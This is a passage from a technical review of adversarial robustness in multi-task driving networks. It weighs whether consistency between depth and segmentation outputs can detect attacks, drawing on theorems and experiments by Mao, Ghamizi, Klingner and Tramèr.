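Setting the thresholds would also require more data. A rate of 0.1% corresponds to one clean image in 1,000, and KITTI provides only 200 validation images. Pooling the tiles from all positions would give 10,000 examples, but a tile of empty sky and a tile full of parked cars have very different normal scores. With a single threshold, the most cluttered tiles would cause most of the false alarms, and the threshold might be too low to catch an attack elsewhere. A separate threshold for each type of tile would avoid this, but each would need a large set of clean examples.

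Another approach first decides whether the image contains an attack and only then locates it. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) does this by checking whether an object detector's predictions remain consistent over time. If they don't, it scores regions of 20 by 20 pixels by their contribution to the inconsistency and covers the most suspicious ones with a neutral colour. Scoring many regions can't cause false alarms by itself, because the defence does it only after the consistency check has raised an alarm. The edge-consistency detector couldn't simply copy this design, because a small patch can escape detection by its whole-image score.

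## Why disagreement between tasks should reveal an attack

The case for consistency checks rests on four premises:

1. Correct outputs describe the same scene, so they constrain each other.
2. An attack changes the outputs in different ways.
3. The resulting disagreement is larger than the disagreement on clean images.
4. Making several outputs wrong together, while keeping them in agreement, costs the attacker much more than making one of them wrong.

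If the first three conditions hold, checking depth against segmentation can catch an attacker who doesn't account for the check. An attacker who knows about it will try to make both outputs wrong in ways that agree, and whether the check still works depends on how hard that is.

### What agreement can prove

If correct outputs must satisfy a constraint, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong. But two outputs that satisfy the constraint can still both be wrong.

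For example, suppose a row of pixels contains one object boundary, which a network could place at any of k positions. Depth and segmentation each give a position, so there are k² possible pairs. The k pairs whose positions match pass the check, and only one of those is correct. So k − 1 of the k² − 1 wrong pairs pass, a share of 1/(k + 1). That is 4 of 24 wrong pairs (17%) with five positions, and 99 of 9,999 (1%) with 100.

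If errors in both outputs were random, a check would miss very few of them. But an attacker doesn't choose errors at random, and the number of wrong pairs that pass grows from 4 to 99. Real checks must also tolerate natural mismatches, such as those caused by kerbs and shadows, so more wrong pairs pass.

### How a shared encoder couples errors

In a multi-task network, both decoders work from the same features. For a small perturbation δ, the two outputs change by approximately

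Δ_depth = A · J · δ

Δ_seg = B · J · δ

The matrix J describes how the features respond to the image, and A and B describe how the two decoders respond to the features. Because A and B differ, an attacker can find a perturbation δ that changes one output and hardly affects the other, as Guo and colleagues did. But the changes in both outputs depend on J · δ, so a perturbation that greatly distorts the features will often damage both.

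Klingner, Bär and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, measured how closely the two kinds of damage go together. They wanted to estimate segmentation quality while a car is driving, when no correct labels are available. A laser scanner can measure distances during the drive, so the system can score the depth map directly, as the share a of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the measured one. It then converts this share into an estimated mIoU:

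estimated mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁ · a + θ₂ · a²

They fitted the three constants on 50 KITTI images and tested the estimate on 150 others. The test images contained Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise, or perturbations from FGSM or PGD, at twelve strengths from 0.25 to 32.

| Shared parts of the two networks | Correlation between depth accuracy and mIoU | Average error of the estimated mIoU (points) | mIoU on clean images (%) |
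|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 7.6 | 35.0 |
| Encoder | 0.84 | 5.3 | 39.4 |
| Encoder and one decoder layer | 0.82 | 5.9 | 40.8 |
| Encoder and four decoder layers | 0.88 | 4.1 | 33.9 |

Even separate networks had a correlation of 0.67, presumably because a strong perturbation ruins the output of almost any network. Sharing the encoder raised it to 0.84, but part of this increase came from training the networks with shared parts on segmentation first, then depth, then both together. When a network with a shared encoder learned both tasks from the start, as is usual, the correlation was 0.77.

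On clean images, depth accuracy and mIoU were not highly correlated. Klingner and colleagues conclude that their estimate works because perturbations make both outputs worse together.

The quality estimate and the consistency check can both work, even though the first relies on depth and segmentation failing together and the second relies on them failing differently. Two outputs can lose the same amount of accuracy while making quite different mistakes, as in the best pairs of Chen and colleagues.

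The two methods also have different weaknesses. An attack that alters only the segmentation would mislead the quality estimate, because depth would still be accurate, but a consistency check could detect the attack if the segmentation contradicted the depth.

### When coupled errors hide an attack

Coupling becomes a problem when the errors themselves are alike. Suppose that depth and segmentation each misplace an object's boundary, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of s pixels. If the correlation between the two errors is r, the gap between the two boundaries has a standard deviation of

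s · √(2 · (1 − r))

| Image | Error of each boundary (s) | Correlation of the errors (r) | Gap between the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 pixel | 0 | 1.4 pixels |
| Attacked | 4 pixels | 0 | 5.7 pixels |
| Attacked | 4 pixels | 0.5 | 4.0 pixels |
| Attacked | 4 pixels | 0.9 | 1.8 pixels |
| Attacked | 4 pixels | 1 | 0 pixels |

If an attack makes the depth and segmentation boundaries each four times as far off as on a clean image, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the gap between the boundaries is only 26% larger. A threshold that allows for normal variation would miss most such attacks.

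Correlation between the depth and segmentation errors does not weaken the check if it is equally strong on clean images. At a correlation of 0.9, the clean gap would be only 0.45 pixels, and the attack would still quadruple it. The check fails when an attack makes the errors more alike than usual. The 2021 results give some reason for concern, because the link between depth and segmentation quality was weak on clean images and appeared under perturbation. However, those results describe the overall quality of each output, not the direction of its errors.

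The detectors' results show that strong attacks push the detection scores beyond the range for clean images. For the edge-consistency detector, however, image noise may explain many of the alarms, and another test suggests that comparing the tasks adds little. Klingner and colleagues applied this detector to single-task networks, where it can compare the image with only one output. Under FGSM attacks on Cityscapes, it detected an average of 73% of attacked images using depth alone and 67% using segmentation alone, compared with 75% using both. At ε = 4, it detected 97% with depth, 98% with segmentation and 100% with both.

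### The theorem of Mao and colleagues

The usual support for the fourth premise is a theorem by Mao and colleagues. They define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that a perturbation of a given size can cause, averaged over images. For very small perturbations, vulnerability is proportional to the average length of the loss gradient.

When an attacker targets M tasks with equal weights, the relevant gradient is the average of the tasks' gradients:

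R = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_M) / M

If the gradients point in different directions, they partly cancel and R is shorter than a typical single gradient. The theorem expresses this through the covariance of each pair of gradients. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, the vulnerability relative to that of a single task simplifies to

√((1 + (M − 1) · ρ) / M)

For two tasks, this is √((1 + ρ)/2).

| Correlation of the gradients | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 100 tasks |
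|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the tasks' gradients were uncorrelated, vulnerability would fall towards zero as the number of tasks grew. Mao and colleagues conclude that no perturbation could fool infinitely many uncorrelated tasks. With a correlation of 0.5, 100 tasks give no more protection than two uncorrelated ones.

A driving network with only two tasks, depth and segmentation, is harder to attack than a single-task network, but not prohibitively so. In the uncorrelated case, an attacker needs a perturbation 1.41 times as strong to raise the average loss by the same amount, for example 5.7 instead of 4. At a correlation of 0.5, a strength of 4.6 is enough.

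### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem applies to perturbations so small that the gradient stays the same as they are added. At the strengths attackers normally use, the gradient changes, which is why PGD recomputes it at each step.

The theorem also assumes that the tasks' gradients have the same distribution and a mean of zero. Mao and colleagues justify the zero mean by saying the network has finished training. But training brings the average gradient with respect to the network's weights close to zero, while the theorem concerns the gradient with respect to the image, which need not average zero.

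The assumption that the gradients are equally long is just as doubtful, since depth and segmentation losses have different scales. Suppose the segmentation gradient has length 1 and the depth gradient has length 10, at right angles to it. Their average has length √(10² + 1²)/2, or about 5, so adding depth makes the joint loss about five times as vulnerable as segmentation alone. Mao and colleagues found in their measurements on indoor images that adding tasks generally shortened the joint gradient, but depth was an exception. They attribute this to the large range of possible depth values.

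How a perturbation is measured also matters. The derivation limits its Euclidean length (the L2 norm), which depends on the sum of the squared changes, while the experiments limit the largest change to any pixel value (the L∞ norm). For example, an image might have two pixel values, with the segmentation loss depending only on the first and the depth loss only on the second. Each loss rises by 1 for each unit of change in its pixel value.

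| Limit on the perturbation | Best joint attack | Rise in each loss | Rise under an attack on that task alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length ε | Change each value by 0.71ε | 0.71ε | ε |
| Largest change ε | Change each value by ε | ε | ε |

Under the second limit, attacking the other task as well doesn't weaken the attack on the first. But if both losses depend on the same pixels and require opposite changes, the attacker has to compromise. The protection then depends on how much the tasks' gradients overlap, which a single correlation doesn't capture.

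### Experiments with additional tasks

Mao and colleagues first treated every pixel of a segmentation as a separate task. As they added randomly chosen pixels to the attacked output, the joint gradient shrank and accuracy under FGSM and PGD rose. The gain slowed as the chosen pixels got closer together, because neighbouring pixels have correlated gradients.

They then compared networks trained on different sets of tasks. On Cityscapes, a joint PGD attack reduced the mIoU from 46.5 to 16.0 in a network that predicted segmentation and depth, while an attack on a segmentation-only network reduced it from 44.8 to 15.8. Depth benefited more from joint training, with an error under attack of 6.08 in the joint network and 6.81 in the depth-only one.

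Multi-task training might also protect a task when the attacker targets only that task. In a test of this on a smaller network, adding segmentation reduced the depth error under 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4 from 10.8 to 9.7, which is still more than five times the clean error of 1.8. Training the network to also reconstruct its input image raised segmentation mIoU under attack from 10.2 to 11.2, still far below the clean mIoU of nearly 50.

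Indoor images gave larger gains. On Taskonomy, Mao and colleagues trained networks on 110 pairings of a main task with an additional one, and 90 were more robust than training on the main task alone. The average improvement was 10%. Adding depth raised the mIoU of segmentation under attack from 13.4 to 19.3, and adding segmentation cut the error of depth under attack by 59%. Other pairings did worse than single-task training. For example, a second measure of depth had a 17% larger error when the network also learned to predict shading.

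These results are somewhat biased towards multi-task training, because for each pairing the researchers tried two weights for the additional task and kept the one that made the network more robust under attack.

Adding a task also helped adversarially trained networks. On Cityscapes, under the Houdini attack, which directly targets mIoU, the adversarially trained segmentation network scored 17.1, and the one that also learned depth scored 19.5.

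### A replication with 935 models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study under more varied conditions. They trained 935 networks on combinations of eleven Taskonomy tasks and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD, usually at strength 8. They confirmed the earlier finding for attacks that limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. When they instead limited the largest change to any pixel value, additional tasks gave no reliable protection, whether the attack targeted one task or several. Protection was also unreliable at strengths above 4.

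Multi-task networks with larger encoders did worse. When the attack targeted one task, 80% of those with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 encoder were more vulnerable than the corresponding single-task networks.

The next table shows some of their results for pairs of equally weighted tasks. Each figure is the increase in a task's error under attack divided by its clean error, so 0.82 means the error rose by 82%.

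| Attacked task | Alone | With segmentation | With depth | With normals | With occlusion edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.82 | – | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Depth | 5.61 | 5.74 | – | 6.88 | 6.41 |
| Normals | 10.82 | 7.43 | 9.48 | – | 9.08 |
| Occlusion edges | 22.57 | 12.93 | 19.29 | 15.16 | – |

Ghamizi and colleagues write that single-task networks were not more vulnerable than multi-task ones for any task. Their figures support this for segmentation and mostly for depth, but surface normals and occlusion edges became less vulnerable with every added task, so the evidence is mixed. Neither depth nor segmentation gained any protection when the two were combined, as they are in the edge-consistency detector.

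Some of the difference between the two studies comes from how they measure the effect of an attack. In the indoor experiment by Mao and colleagues, adding depth raised the mIoU of attacked segmentation by 45%, which looks like a large gain. Ghamizi and colleagues instead measure how much an attack increases the error, defined as 1 minus the mIoU. By that measure, the attack in the indoor experiment increased the error by about 53% without depth and 50% with it, so the same gain looks small.

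The task weights used in training also mattered, but only against ordinary PGD. Optimised weights reduced the relative increase in depth error from 5.74 to 1.25 in a network that predicted both depth and segmentation. Under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size during the attack, the increase was 18.27 with optimised weights and 17.17 with equal ones. An attack that rebalanced the tasks' gradients at every step also removed the advantage. Testing with ordinary PGD can therefore make a multi-task network look much safer than it is, which is a reason for caution about detectors tested only with fixed loss weights.

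Ghamizi and colleagues argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than the number of tasks. They derive an upper limit on how much adding a task to a joint attack can raise vulnerability. With equal weights, the limit is ε times the sum of the new task's gradient length and the largest gradient length among the existing tasks. This limit doesn't prove that vulnerability will rise, but it often rose in their experiments, especially when they added segmentation.

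The replication doesn't cover road scenes. The preprint of *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* says the researchers left out Cityscapes because segmentation datasets like it are less varied and networks trained on them are weak even against single-task attacks. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes the literature on robustness as mixed. In its own tests with ordinary image corruptions, multi-task training slightly helped depth estimation.

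### Higher losses are not the same as disagreement

Even if additional tasks always reduced vulnerability, this would not establish the fourth premise. The theorem limits how far an attacker can raise the average loss, but the average loss doesn't determine whether the outputs agree. Two outputs can have large losses whether they contradict each other or describe the same false scene.

Klingner and colleagues nevertheless cite the theorem to support their suggestion that damaging the predictions conflicts with evading the edge-consistency detector. In the theorem's terms, the gradients of the two goals would be negatively correlated. A correlation of −0.5 would halve the attacker's progress compared with pursuing a single goal. Such a conflict is possible, but they don't report the correlation, and the goals may conflict much less if the attacker aims for a particular false scene in which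 depth and segmentation already agree.

The first and fourth premises are also in tension. A consistency check needs tasks whose outputs constrain each other closely, but the theorem gives the most protection when the tasks' gradients are uncorrelated. Closely related outputs don't necessarily have correlated gradients, but a shared encoder makes this more likely. If both decoders use the same features to recognise a car, suppressing those features would push both towards predicting a scene without it. The gradients for that attack would have a correlation close to 1, and the second task would make the attack almost no harder.

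Researchers could measure this directly by choosing a false but consistent scene, calculating the gradient that moves each output towards it, and comparing the two gradients. A low or negative correlation across many images would support the premise much better than a rise in average loss does.

### A car missing from both outputs

Suppose a car stands 10 metres ahead on an open road and a perturbation removes it from both outputs. The segmentation labels its pixels as road, and the depth map shows the road surface continuing where the car is. The outputs now agree at least as well as before, and perhaps better, because the mismatch that normally occurs where the tyres meet the road disappears too.

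The edge-consistency detector can catch this error only by using the image, where the car's outline is still visible. The segmentation–image and image–depth scores should both fall, perhaps enough to trigger the alarm. But the outline now appears in the image and in neither prediction, as a shadow's does on a clean image, and a single car may cover too little of the image to lower the average score much.

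A laser scanner would give clearer evidence, since it would measure 10 metres where the depth map shows more distant road. But the system would have to compare the distances locally, because one missing car would barely change a score for the whole image.

Nobody appears to have tested this attack on a shared-encoder driving network with a consistency check, but its parts have been shown separately. Researchers have removed vehicles from depth maps and pedestrians from segmentations in separate single-task networks. The combined patch in *Adversarial Manhole* does the reverse, making an obstacle appear in both outputs where the road is empty.

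### From a robust detector to a robust network

Very strong detection results also warrant doubt for a more general reason. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that if a classifier has a reliable detector, then another classifier exists that resists perturbations half as strong without flagging any inputs.

The proof calls a detector robust on an image x at strength ε if it meets two conditions. It must accept the clean image and give the right class. For every perturbed image within ε of x, it must either give the right class or raise an alarm. The new classifier receives an image z, which an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from x, and works as follows:

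1. It runs the detector on z. If there is no alarm, it returns the class.
2. If there is an alarm, it searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class of that image.

The search always succeeds, because x lies within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. Any other accepted image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from x, so its class must also be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

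The search would take far too long in practice, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier. But the search needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that researchers know of no way to gain robustness just by using more computation. A detection result that implies a much more robust classifier is therefore suspicious. He examined 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best that existed. One detector implied 75% accuracy at a perturbation strength where the best classifier reached 30%. He attributes such results mainly to testing the detectors against weak attacks.

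The theorem covers outputs that consist of one class label, but its proof doesn't depend on this. The argument extends to depth maps and segmentations if "the right class" is replaced with a definition of an acceptable output, such as a segmentation with at least a certain mIoU or one that shows every pedestrian. If the detector accepts the clean image, and every accepted image within ε of it has an acceptable output, the same search finds an acceptable output for any perturbation up to ε/2. This holds however the detector works, so checking several tasks doesn't avoid the result.

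This gives a way to judge Klingner and colleagues' proposal to combine a robust network for weak perturbations with their detector for strong ones. Suppose the network withstood every perturbation up to ε = 8 and the detector caught every one from there to ε = 32, the highest strength they tested. The search would then produce acceptable outputs up to ε = 16, twice the strength the network withstands. For comparison, the mIoU of Mao and colleagues' adversarially trained depth-and-segmentation network dropped from 43.3 to 22.0 under PGD at ε = 4. The combination would imply a large advance in robust segmentation, so it is more likely that better attacks would defeat it.

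Applying this comparison to published results requires the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the error rate on clean images. Tramèr estimates that the share of images on which a defence fails is at most the sum of these three. An AUC alone gives no useful estimate, so the comparison can't be applied to the headline results of Chen and colleagues. Dense outputs also require a standard for acceptable predictions and a measurement of how often clean predictions meet it.

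The proof doesn't cover printed patches, because the size of a patch doesn't behave like a distance. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image each change a small area, but a single patch covering both would fill almost the whole image. Two small changes can therefore combine into a very large one, so the argument that two changes of size ε/2 add up to at most ε fails.
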